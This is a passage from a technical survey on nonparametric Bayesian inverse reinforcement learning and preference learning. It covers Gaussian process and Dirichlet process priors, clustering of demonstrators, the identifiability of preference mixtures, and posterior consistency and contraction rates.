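The GP with random questions predicted answers no better than the linear model, so with this little data the wider space improved accuracy only when combined with well-chosen questions. In simulations with a truly linear reward, the linear model learned faster, but the GP eventually caught up. This slower learning is a modest drawback, though the simulations used at most four features, and Bıyık and colleagues note that GP regression becomes computationally heavy as the number of features grows.

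*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to people who can't tell similar options apart and to people with several conflicting utilities.

### Full support

A prior has full support on a class of functions if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every function in the class. Take any continuous reward r₀ over a closed, bounded range of features, and any tolerance ε > 0. Under a prior with full support on the continuous functions,

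P(|r(x) − r₀(x)| < ε for every x in the range) > 0

A GP prior can widen the space of rewards in the sense that it does not rule out any continuous function of the features.

Not every GP has full support. A GP with mean 0 can come arbitrarily close to a function exactly when weighted sums of its kernel, centred at different inputs, can. The course notes *Computational Statistics Gaussian Processes* state that such sums of the squared exponential kernel can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, so this kernel has full support. The Matérn kernels, which produce rougher functions, also have it. The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ does not, because it produces only straight lines through the origin. A GP with that kernel is the one-weight model with a Gaussian prior on the weight. Similarly, a polynomial kernel of degree three produces only polynomials of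 degree three or less.

A learned kernel can lose full support during training. GPIRL's kernel has it only while every relevance weight is above zero. If the demonstrations barely vary a feature that matters, the penalty may push its weight to zero, and the learner is back to a missing feature even though the feature is in the data. (A fixed number of inducing points also limits which functions GPIRL can represent.)

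Full support also guarantees only a positive probability, which can be very small. Suppose the café has seven chairs and Ana hates to stand, so her reward drops by 2 between 5 and 10 people. Under the prior in the example, the chance of a drop at least that big is about 1 in 50,000. Enough data would overcome this, but with less data the learner would smooth over the drop and overestimate how much Ana enjoys a café with eight people. The same problem arises in the binary world. A squared exponential GP gives positive probability to rewards arbitrarily close to any assignment over its 512 possible blocks, yet GPIRL generalised poorly there.

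### What stays fixed

The kernel determines how smooth rewards are under the prior. Functions drawn with the squared exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable, which TU Delft's *Gaussian Processes* notes is not always desirable. Matérn kernels have a parameter that controls how many derivatives the functions have. Both kinds are usually stationary, meaning that the covariance depends only on x − x′, so the reward is equally smooth everywhere under the prior. For rewards that are flat over wide regions and then change suddenly, Levine and colleagues used a kernel that stretches part of each feature's range. But someone has to suspect this structure before choosing such a kernel. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of choosing a kernel among the fundamental limitations of GP methods.

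These models of demonstrations also assume that the reward depends only on the current state, or on the state and action. Ana's second coffee of the morning may be worth less to her than the first, but a reward that depends only on location gives both the same value. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on history, using a small machine that changes state as events occur. In one of their grid worlds, reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent is carrying coffee, and strong coffee earns twice as much as weak. Their learner averaged a reward of 2.0 per episode, against 1.37 for the noisy expert it learned from. However, they had to give it the machine's number of states in advance. A GP could also handle the second coffee if the designer made "coffees so far" part of the state, but the designer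 would have to think of including it.

Making the prior more flexible doesn't change the form of the likelihood either. If Ana goes to a café purely out of habit, a GP can fit a reward that makes the habit look like a preference, and this reward will usually fit better than any linear one because the GP's space of rewards is wider. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates the likelihood from data, but it needs earlier tasks in which the person's reward is already known.

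The last limit is that a GP can only learn rewards that depend on its input features. Bıyık and colleagues say that GPs make features easier to design, but that someone still has to design them because a robot's full movement has too many dimensions to use directly. In the example where Ana liked coffee and disliked crowds, a GP over coffee alone does no better than the linear model. Coffee is either present or absent, so the GP learns only two rewards, and the difference between them is the linear model's weight w.

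Recording coffee strength would give the GP a curve to learn, but could make the result more misleading. If crowded cafés happened to serve the strongest coffee, the GP would infer that Ana dislikes strong coffee when she actually dislikes crowds. It could closely fit even a nonlinear relationship between strength and crowding, and with enough data it would report a narrow credible interval around the wrong curve.

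## How do Dirichlet process priors let the number of rewards grow?

A Gaussian process can give one reward function almost any shape, but data often come from several people who want different things. Suppose a camera in Ana's town records walks without recording who took them. Ana walks to the café and Ben walks to the park. No single reward describes both people, and the best compromise makes the two places about equally attractive, which is wrong for both Ana and Ben. To fit two rewards instead, a designer would first have to know that there are two kinds of walker. With a Dirichlet process (DP) prior, the learner infers the number of rewards along with the rewards themselves.

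### The Chinese restaurant process

A DP has two settings: a base distribution G₀ over rewards and a concentration α. A draw G from the DP is itself a probability distribution over rewards. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, give the usual definition: for any division of the space of rewards into regions X₁ to X_r,

(G(X₁), …, G(X_r)) ~ Dirichlet(αG₀(X₁), …, αG₀(X_r))

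On average, G gives each region the same probability as G₀ does. But G puts all its probability on separate points, even if G₀ is smooth, so several demonstrations can share exactly the same reward. Demonstrations that share a reward form a cluster.

The Chinese restaurant process describes the same prior more concretely. Demonstrations arrive one at a time, like customers at a restaurant with unlimited tables, and all demonstrations at a table share a reward. Demonstration i joins a table that already has c demonstrations with probability c / (i − 1 + α), and starts a new table with probability α / (i − 1 + α). Each new table gets a reward drawn from G₀. The first three demonstrations can group in five ways.

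| Grouping | Second customer's choice | Third customer's choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Third alone | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second alone | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First alone | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| All separate | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The order in which customers arrive doesn't affect the probability of a grouping, so it doesn't matter which customer sits alone. Customers are more likely to join larger tables, and new tables become rarer as more customers arrive. With α = 1, the expected number of tables is 1.8 after 3 demonstrations, 3.6 after 20 and 7.5 after 1,000. With α = 5, it is 8.5 after 20.

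### Several people with different rewards

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, apply this prior to demonstrations from an unknown number of people. They assume that each demonstration follows one fixed reward, a weighted sum of given features, and that the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. G₀ gives each weight an independent normal prior.

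Earlier work offered two alternatives to a Dirichlet process prior. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) inferred a separate reward for each demonstration under a shared prior, without grouping demonstrations that might have the same reward. Another method grouped them, but the designer had to specify the number of groups.

Choi and Kim compared the approaches on a simulated highway with three drivers. Two liked to drive fast without colliding, one in the left lane and one in the right. The third liked to drive more slowly and hit other cars. The learner saw three 40-step demonstrations from each driver. Over ten sets of data, the DP method found 3.1 clusters on average, and acting on its rewards fell 0.36 short of the achievable value. Inferring a separate reward for each demonstration gave a shortfall of 0.52. The older clustering method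 had a shortfall of 4.53 with up to three groups and 0.89 with up to six, because it often got stuck at a poor local optimum.

In a test with the game *Mario Bros*, four players with different styles each supplied three games, and the learner grouped the games into five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and split the enemy killer's games between two clusters. The rewards for those two clusters gave killing enemies the same weight, but one penalized coins more. The number of clusters is therefore an unreliable estimate of how many kinds of people there are, and for some models it stays unreliable even with unlimited data.

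The DP also gives probability α / (α + M) to the next demonstration having a new reward after M demonstrations. With nine demonstrations and α = 1, that is 10%. A learner with a fixed list of three drivers would have to treat a fourth driver as one of those three.

### One sweep of the sampler

Twenty demonstrations can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways, so a learner cannot calculate the posterior by listing every grouping. A Gibbs sampler instead updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. In the long run, it visits each grouping roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

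Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a version with two stages per sweep. The first stage takes each demonstration out of its cluster and assigns it again:

P(existing cluster k) ∝ n_k × P(demonstration | reward of k)

P(new cluster) ∝ α × P(demonstration | new reward)

Here n_k is the number of other demonstrations in cluster k, and the new reward is a fresh draw from G₀.

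Suppose each demonstration in Ana's town covers three mornings. One cluster has two demonstrations and a reward of 2 for the café, and another has one demonstration and a reward of 2 for the park. The sampler reassigns Ben, who went to the park on all three mornings. Let α and β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose the new reward makes both directions equally good.

| Cluster | Weight from the prior | Probability of Ben's three walks | Chance of assignment |
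|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 2 | 0.0045 | 1% |
| Park | 1 | 0.632 | 83% |
| New | 1 | 0.125 | 16% |

The café cluster is larger, but its reward fits Ben's walks so poorly that the fit outweighs the difference in size. If the learner had data from only one of his mornings, it would assign him to the park cluster with probability 51%. Clustering works much better when each demonstration contains several choices by the same person.

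The second stage adjusts the rewards. For each cluster, the sampler proposes adding a little random noise to the weights, and accepts with probability

min(1, new prior × new likelihood / (old prior × old likelihood))

Suppose Ben has joined the park cluster, whose two demonstrations now contain six walks to the park, and the sampler proposes raising the park's reward from 2 to 2.2. The change makes the six walks 15% more likely, but the larger reward is 34% less likely under a standard normal prior. The sampler therefore accepts the proposal with probability 0.76. After many sweeps, the learner discards the results of the early sweeps and treats the rest as samples from the posterior.

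### A test with known types

Katupilla and Lakshminath tried this sampler on a 10 by 10 version of the objectworld. Sixteen yes-or-no features recorded the colours of the two nearest objects. Ten of the 20 simulated demonstrations came from "red-lovers", who valued red and disliked blue, and ten from "blue-lovers" with the opposite tastes. Each demonstration lasted 20 steps.

With α = 5 and 500 sweeps, the learner found two clusters and sorted every demonstration correctly, giving an adjusted Rand index of 1.000. This index measures how well two groupings agree about which demonstrations belong together, and random groupings score about 0. Maximum-entropy IRL with a single reward scored 0.000, but any method that puts every demonstration in one group gets that score, so it doesn't measure how good the reward it learned was.

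Adding ten demonstrations from "black-lovers" lowered the index to 0.58. The grid contained no blue objects, so the blue-lovers only avoided red, and their walks looked much like the black-lovers'. Values of α from 5 to 15 did not raise the index, since allowing more rewards does little to separate two that lead to similar behaviour. Katupilla and Lakshminath then searched 20 random grids and found only one with all three colours, where the index was 0.48. They write that the learner identified three clusters in all runs, but on this second grid it did so only briefly, between sweeps 150 and 250, and then kept merging the blue-lovers with the black-lovers.

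The two-type result was also sensitive to how the sampler was run. In tests with 300 sweeps from one random seed, no value of α gave the correct number of clusters:

| Concentration α | Clusters found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the sampler needs more sweeps. They may be right, but their main run had already settled on two clusters by about sweep 250, and a run of only 100 sweeps scored 0.800. The sampler's random path probably affects the result too, so a single perfect run is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

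The demonstrations were divided among several processors to speed up the sampler, and the clusters were merged after each of the 100 sweeps in a run.

| Workers | Seconds | Speedup | Adjusted Rand index | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.182 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 | 1.370 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 | 1.152 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 | 1.189 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 | 1.169 |

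The clustering failed because each worker adjusted its own copy of the rewards. The program merged two clusters only if their weights agreed to within a millionth, so copies of the same cluster soon counted as different ones. As a result, 16 workers ended with 16 to 18 clusters. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose letting one process update all the rewards, which should fix this particular problem.

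They also conclude from the stable weight error that the workers inferred the rewards accurately, but a stable error can still be large. The weight error is the distance d between the true and inferred weights after scaling both to length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − d²/2. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.25 in absolute value. The single-reward baseline had an error of 1.194, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.29. The main run had an error of 1.355 and a cosine of about 0.08, so it did not recover the weights that distinguish the clusters, even though its clustering was perfect.

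The inferred rewards may still have been useful. Every cell has exactly one nearest colour, so adding the same number to all eight nearest-colour weights would change no one's behaviour but could change the cosine a lot. Measuring how much reward a policy loses when it follows the inferred weights, as Choi and Kim did, would show whether they were useful, but Katupilla and Lakshminath measured only clustering, weight error and running time.

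### Splitting one demonstration into subgoals

One person can also pursue several goals in turn. Ana might walk to the square to see her friend, go on to the café and then return home. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this by treating each step as a customer, whereas Choi and Kim treat each whole demonstration as one. Each table has a subgoal, with a reward that is a positive constant at one state and zero everywhere else. The person chooses each step by the Boltzmann rule for its table's subgoal.

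Their sampler alternates between assigning steps to tables and choosing a subgoal for each table. To save computation, it considers only states the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals. This assumes the demonstrator eventually reached every subgoal. If Ana set out for the café but turned back in the rain, the learner could not infer that she was heading there.

Michini and How tested the subgoal method on a 20 by 20 grid where the demonstrator passed through four subgoals and ended where it began. The method recovered all four locations, while three methods that assume a single reward failed to converge to a policy that matched the demonstrations. The subgoal method did about as well as the others when the demonstrations were generated from a single reward. The simulated demonstrator always acted optimally, so these tests provide little evidence about how the method handles human mistakes.

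In an earlier test with three subgoals, the sampler found the right locations within 100 iterations, but it was still unclear which subgoal some of the steps were for, just as Ana's walk to the square could be for her friend or for the coffee.

The Chinese restaurant process also ignores the order of the steps, so it can't represent a rule for when someone changes goals. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network to infer the current goal from what has happened so far. In one simulation, an agent becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier, and the network tracks this change. In data from thirsty mice in a maze, the method recovered three goals: finding water, returning home and exploring. But the user has to set the number of goals in advance. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the fit to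 new data levelled off when they tried four. They say nonparametric methods avoid this choice but "scale poorly".

### The Indian buffet process

The Indian buffet process is a related prior that lets each customer take several dishes, whereas a customer in the Chinese restaurant sits at only one table. The first customer takes a Poisson-distributed number of dishes with mean a. Customer i then takes each existing dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and adds a Poisson-distributed number of new dishes with mean a/i. If a is 2, the third customer has a 2/3 chance of taking each dish that both earlier customers took and a 1/3 chance of taking each dish that only one of them took, and adds 2/3 of a new dish on average.

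Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this process to learn which combinations of features matter. The customers are simple yes-or-no features that an expert supplies, such as "within three cells of red". Each dish is a composite feature that is true when all its customers are true, and the learner can negate any of them, as in "near red and not near blue". The reward is a weighted sum of the composites, and another prior favours using few of the simple features.

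In the objectworld, this method learned a reward from 4 composites, whereas FIRL used 21. It performed about as well as GPIRL when the demonstrator was optimal and better when the demonstrator sometimes acted at random. On the simulated highway, it did slightly worse than GPIRL. The true objectworld reward was also built from such composites, which suited the prior.

Choi and Kim also tested their method on 500 real taxi trips in San Francisco. It predicted 86.3% of turns correctly, against 85.0% for a Bayesian method with only the simple features and 77.1% for the shortest path. The learned composites are easy to interpret, and the most heavily penalised was a hard left turn. With M simple features, there are at most 3^M composites, because each simple feature can be present, negated or absent. The buffet process therefore draws from a very large but finite set of composites, and the method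 can't add a simple feature that the expert left out.

### When choices cannot reveal the types

In all these methods, each cluster draws on many choices, but data for training language models often consist of single comparisons with no record of who made them. Suppose a survey asks each person in Ana's town once whether they prefer the café or the park, and half choose each. Everyone might be indifferent and answer at random, or half the town might always prefer the café and the other half the park. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous answers to a question reveal only the average preference. Both explanations give the data the same probability, so even with a DP prior, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds, however many people answer.

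Asking each person twice can. If the two answers are independent given the person's type, then

P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ/2

where τ is the variance between people in their average answer, coded as +1 or −1. In the indifferent town, both probabilities are 50% and τ is 0. In the divided town, the first is 50%, the second is 0 and τ is 1. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would make the town look more divided than it is. To find out how many people have no preference, the survey also has to let them say so.

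Comparing more options helps if the number of types is small. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairwise choices among at least five options almost always identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types. Five options give 10 choice probabilities, and two types have 9 unknowns: four relative rewards each, plus the share of people in the first type. With four options there are only 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns.

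"Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this generic identifiability, as opposed to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions apart from swapping the labels of the types. One exception occurs when two equally common types have exactly opposite rewards, because every comparison then splits evenly, however many options there are and however strong the preferences are.

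The result also depends on knowing that there are two types. With three types and five options, there are 14 unknowns but still only 10 pairwise probabilities. Since a DP allows any number of types, it can always include mixtures that a fixed set of pairwise probabilities cannot distinguish.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that identifying types requires comparisons of three options. Suppose half of a town ranks the café first, the square second and the park third, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it also would in a town where all six possible rankings were equally common. But if people rank all three, the square never comes first in the first town and comes first a third of the time in the second. Zhang and colleagues review earlier methods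 that get similar information from several comparisons by the same person.

Even a learner that needs only the average reward has this problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a learner cannot identify this average from anonymous preferences. If three quarters of people value the café 1 more than the park and the rest value the park 5 more than the café, people choose the café 55% of the time. They would choose it just as often if everyone valued it 0.2 more than the park. But the average reward is 0.5 higher for the park in the first case and 0.2 higher for the café in the second.

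### The form of each reward

A DP lets the number of rewards grow, but each reward still comes from the base distribution G₀. If G₀ gives no weight to a kind of reward, adding clusters will not produce it. In the models of Choi and Kim (2012) and of Katupilla and Lakshminath, every reward is linear in the given features.

Suppose again that Ana likes some company but hates crowds. On quiet mornings she picks the fuller of two cafés, and on busy mornings the emptier one. A linear reward can't represent both choices, so a DP learner may treat each morning as a separate demonstration and infer two types of person, one who likes company and one who dislikes it. These types fit her past choices, but the learner has represented one nonlinear reward as two linear ones. If Ana next chooses between a nearly empty café and a packed one, the two types predict opposite choices, and the learner can't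 determine which type will apply.

A designer could avoid this by making G₀ a Gaussian process. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) instead use neural networks to allow more forms of reward function. One network turns the given features into features shared by all types, a smaller network for each type turns those into rewards, and a Chinese restaurant process determines the number of types. They consider full Bayesian inference impractical for such a model, so their method returns a single estimate of each reward, without a posterior to show how uncertain that estimate is.

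Extra clusters can also hide errors in the behavioural model. If half the walkers in Ana's town never visit the park because they have never heard of it, a DP learner may infer a group of people who dislike parks.

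## When does a nonparametric posterior converge to the truth?

A learner may fail to find Ana's reward even if a GP prior rules out no continuous reward and a DP prior rules out no number of types. The space may contain so many wrong rewards that some always fit the data about as well as the right one. Posterior consistency theorems give conditions under which this cannot happen. They assume the behavioural model is correct, so they apply only to errors in the space of rewards.

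A posterior is consistent at a parameter value θ₀ if, when θ₀ generates the data, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ₀ goes to 1 as the sample size grows. The same prior can give a posterior that is consistent at one value of θ₀ and inconsistent at another.

### Doob's theorem

Suppose we draw a parameter θ from the prior and then generate independent observations from the distribution θ specifies. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior then converges to θ with probability 1. Apart from technical conditions, his theorem assumes only identifiability, meaning that different parameters give the observations different distributions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof.

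The proof starts from the fact that unlimited data would determine θ. The long-run frequencies of all possible outcomes determine the distribution of the observations, and only one θ has that distribution. For any quantity g(θ), the learner's estimate is its expected value given the data so far. These estimates form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value, and under mild conditions such a sequence converges. Its limit is the expected value of g(θ) given all the data, which is g(θ). If g is 1 inside a neighbourhood and 0 outside, the estimate is the posterior probability of that neighbourhood, so this probability goes to 1 if θ is inside.

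However, "with probability 1" means probability under the prior. A designer who puts the whole prior on one reward satisfies the theorem, but the posterior is wrong for everyone with a different reward. Miller considers this an objection to bad priors more than to the theorem. If the parameter space is a countable union of finite-dimensional spaces and the prior has positive density everywhere, consistency can fail only on a set of parameters with zero volume. Nobile used this in 1994 to prove consistency for mixtures with an unknown but finite number of components. With a similar prior over the types of walker in Ana's town, the posterior would almost always converge to the right types, provided the types were identifiable from the data.

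In infinite-dimensional spaces the exceptions can be far more numerous, even under a prior that looks sensible. Suppose Ana's reward rises steadily until a café holds seven people and then falls steadily, with a sharp corner at seven. A GP with the squared exponential kernel has full support, but its draws are infinitely differentiable with probability 1, so the prior gives probability zero to the set of all rewards with a corner. Doob's theorem would still hold if the posterior failed to converge to the truth for every reward in that set.

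*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) suggests that Doob's theorem may be all a Bayesian needs, since someone who fully believes the prior expects no exceptions. But most designers who choose the squared exponential kernel don't believe that people's rewards have infinitely many derivatives, so they need a theorem about particular rewards.

### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz published such a theorem in 1965. It has two conditions:

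- **Kullback-Leibler support.** For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of parameters whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε.
- **Tests.** For every neighbourhood of θ₀, there are rules that use n observations to decide between θ₀ and the parameters outside the neighbourhood. As n grows, the chance of error must go to zero under θ₀, and the largest chance of error under any outside parameter must go to zero too.

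The posterior probability outside the neighbourhood then goes to zero exponentially fast. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, prove this by writing the posterior probability of a set A as a fraction:

P(A | data) = ∫_A [L(θ) / L(θ₀)] dΠ(θ) / ∫ [L(θ) / L(θ₀)] dΠ(θ)

Here L is the likelihood of all n observations and Π is the prior. The integral in the numerator is over only the parameters in A, and the one in the denominator is over all parameters.

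KL support means that the prior puts some probability arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence, which keeps the denominator from shrinking too fast. Suppose Ana chooses between a café and a bench 1,000 times, and her true weight on coffee is 1. Weights between 0.9 and 1.1 have a KL divergence below 0.001 per choice, so their likelihood is typically at least exp(−1), or 37%, of the true weight's. A weight of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.026, so its likelihood is typically about 4 trillionths of the true weight's. Because the prior puts some probability on weights close enough to the truth, for every b > 0 the denominator eventually exceeds exp(−nb).

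The top of the fraction shrinks if tests can distinguish the true weight from wrong ones. For example, the learner could conclude that the weight is 1 if Ana picks the café more than 68% of the time, and that it is 0.5 or less otherwise. After 1,000 choices, the chance of error is below 1 in 5,000, whether the true weight is 1 or at most 0.5. If such tests exist, the top falls below exp(−nc) for some fixed c > 0, so choosing b smaller than c makes the whole fraction go to zero.

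The tests have to distinguish the truth from averages of wrong parameters as well as from each wrong parameter, because the top of the fraction is an average. Suppose Ana is indifferent between the café and the bench, and A contains the weights +1 and −1. An equal mixture of the two weights predicts that she picks the café half the time, as indifference does. The mixture therefore can't be distinguished from the truth using single choices, but it can using pairs, because two choices made with the same weight agree 61% of the time under the mixture and 50% under indifference. Choi and Ramamoorthi's version of the theorem accordingly allows the test to use blocks of several observations.

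Without KL support, the bottom can shrink as fast as the top, and the posterior settles on the nearest available reward, as in Berk's theorem. Without tests, the data may never separate a wrong reward from the right one. The learner that could not tell whether Ana came for the friend or the coffee had this problem, and its odds between the two would stay at their prior value forever. (KL support is not strictly necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* describes a model in which no prior has it, although the posterior is consistent.)

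A GP with full support has KL support for comparisons. If a reward is within ε of Ana's everywhere, it changes the difference between any two options by less than 2ε, so the KL divergence between her choice probabilities and those implied by that reward is below 4ε². The GP also has KL support for demonstrations under the Boltzmann rule, because changing every reward by at most ε changes Q* by at most ε / (1 − γ), or 10ε when γ is 0.9. The other requirement, that suitable tests exist, is harder to meet.

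### Keeping wild rewards in check

Choi and Ramamoorthi show that with KL support alone, the posterior converges weakly, meaning that it gets any finite list of averages right. A reward that swings up and down with every few cents of price could match Ana's average choices over every broad range of prices and still be wrong at most individual prices. An infinite-dimensional space may contain so many rewards like this that no single test can distinguish all of them from the true reward.

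The usual remedy is a sieve, a sequence of sets that grow with the sample size n. The number of small balls needed to cover the set must grow no faster than exp(cn), for a small constant c (the logarithm of this number is called the metric entropy). The prior probability outside the set must also be exponentially small. Statistical tests can then rule out the wrong rewards inside the sieve, and those outside have too little prior weight to matter. For example, *A Bayesian approach to functional regression* (2023) uses a sieve of models with at most p components and lets p increase with n.

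Andrew Barron showed that, given KL support, the posterior converges exponentially fast if and only if a split of this kind exists. Choi and Ramamoorthi give an example of a posterior that converges more slowly than exponentially, so a prior that fails Barron's condition may still be consistent.

These theorems also assume that the observations are independent and come from one distribution. Choi and Ramamoorthi show that the analogue of Doob's theorem can fail for independent observations with different distributions. Value learning often departs further from the assumption. For example, the robot that learned mini-golf chose each question based on earlier answers, so its data depended on what it had already learned.

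### How much data it takes

Consistency describes where the posterior ends up with unlimited data, and the contraction rate describes how fast it gets there. The rate is a sequence of distances ε_n, shrinking to zero, such that the posterior probability of being farther than a constant times ε_n from the truth goes to zero as the sample size n grows.

For GP priors, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, derive the rate from a single function:

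φ(ε) = inf{‖h‖² : |h − r₀| < ε everywhere} − log P(|r| < ε everywhere)

In the first term, h ranges over weighted sums of kernel functions and their limits, and ‖h‖ measures how complicated h is. The term is large if only a complicated h comes within ε of the true reward r₀. The second term depends only on the prior and is larger for rougher priors, whose draws rarely stay close to zero. The posterior contracts at rate ε_n if φ(ε_n) ≤ nε_n².

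The two terms balance when the draws are as smooth as the truth. The rate is then

n^(−α / (2α + d))

where d is the number of inputs and α is the smoothness. Roughly, α = 1 means that the reward can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its inputs, and α = 2 means the same for its slope. No method of any kind has a better worst-case rate over such functions.

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2 + d/α) times as much data:

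| Inputs | Data needed to halve the error, α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 5 | 128 times | 23 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 128 times |
| 20 | 4.2 million times | 4,096 times |

For a model with a fixed number of weights, halving the error takes 4 times as much data. A Gaussian process over 20 features can in principle represent almost any reward, but if the reward has no structure beyond smoothness α = 1, learning it accurately would take more choices than anyone could collect.

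Convergence is slower still when the prior's smoothness doesn't match the truth's. Brownian motion is a GP whose draws are very jagged, with smoothness about 1/2. With this prior, van der Vaart and van Zanten find a rate of n^(−1/4) however smooth the truth is, so halving the error for a one-input reward with α = 2 takes 16 times as much data, compared with 5.7 times under a matched prior. Castillo (2008) proved matching lower bounds in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, so a better proof could not give a faster rate.

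Designers rarely know how smooth a person's reward is. *Adaptive Bayesian estimation using a Gaussian random field with inverse Gamma bandwidth* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2009) therefore also puts a prior on the length-scale of the squared exponential kernel. A shorter length-scale makes the draws rougher, and the posterior can put more weight on whichever scales fit the data. The paper proves that, with this one prior, the posterior converges at the best rate for every α, up to a factor that grows with log n. The result also covers yes-or-no data and rewards with corners, so it fills the gap that Doob's theorem left. The paper's theorem doesn't cover GPIRL, because GPIRL returns a single reward instead of a posterior.

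Even with adaptation, the rate depends on the number of inputs, d. For extremely smooth functions, the 2009 rate improves to (log n)^(d + 1) times n^(−1/2), the rate for a model with a fixed number of weights. With 20 inputs and a million observations, the logarithmic factor is about 10^24, so the bound is useless at any realistic sample size.

Structure in the reward can help. If Ana's reward depends on only two of the 20 features and the learner knows which, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, as in the table. If her reward is a sum of 20 separate functions, one for each feature, van der Vaart and van Zanten's 2008 result on sums of GPs implies that the posterior converges at the one-input rate, with a constant that grows with the number of features. However, such a sum can't represent interactions between features, like the one between colours in the objectworld.

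In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) study the related problem of learning the distribution of a set of images. ImageNet pictures have more than 150,000 dimensions, but one estimate puts their intrinsic dimension at no more than 19. Even with 19 dimensions and α = 2, the standard theory implies that reducing the error tenfold takes more than 10^11 times as much data, whereas real image generators improve much faster. Goyal and Póczos attribute the gap to structure that smoothness doesn't capture. They prove that the error falls roughly as √(k/n) if the prior concentrates on well-separated clusters in a precise sense, with a "sparse dimension" of k. However, they assume that the learner knows the true prior, and a learner that assumed the wrong clusters would again have a misspecified model.

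Data from other people might also help. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a learner estimates Q-values for one task using data from others as well. If every task has some variation of its own, the extra data can improve the constants, but the convergence rate still depends on how much data the learner has from the task itself. Pooling improves the rate when all the tasks share one underlying function.

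### From choices to rewards

Van der Vaart and van Zanten's 2008 theorem for yes-or-no data also covers comparisons, though they do not discuss them. If a reward r has a GP prior, the difference r(x) − r(x′) is a GP over pairs of options, and the Bradley-Terry model applies the logistic function to this difference, which the theorem allows. Suppose a designer draws pairs independently from a fixed distribution and Ana's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then the posterior contracts around her true choice probabilities, at the rate for a function of one option rather than two.

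The theorem averages the error over the pairs in the data. If only one pair in 10,000 includes a packed café, the learner could be completely wrong about packed cafés and still have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. *Equivalence of Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions and Bayes Estimators* (Liu and Li, 2020) proves near-optimal GP rates for the largest error as well as the average one, but it assumes that the learner observes the function's values with Gaussian noise, whereas Ana reports only choices.

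The learner needs her rewards as well as her choice probabilities. Statisticians call this an inverse problem because the data depend on the unknown f only through Kf, where K is a known transformation. Knapik and Salomond (2014), in *A general approach to posterior contraction in nonparametric inverse problems*, explain that contraction around the true Kf is not enough, because two very different f may give almost the same Kf even if no two give exactly the same one. They consider the largest distance that f can be from the truth while Kf is within δ of its true value. If the posterior contracts around the true Kf and concentrates on sets of f where this distance goes to zero with δ, it also converges to the true f, at a rate that depends on how fast the distance shrinks.

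Vollmer (2013), in *Posterior Consistency for Bayesian Inverse Problems through Stability and Regression Results*, uses the same idea to infer the permeability of rock from measurements of underground pressure. He assumes a stability bound b, meaning that two unknowns whose effects differ by δ differ by at most b(δ). If the posterior for the effects contracts at rate ε_n, the posterior for the unknown contracts at rate b(ε_n).

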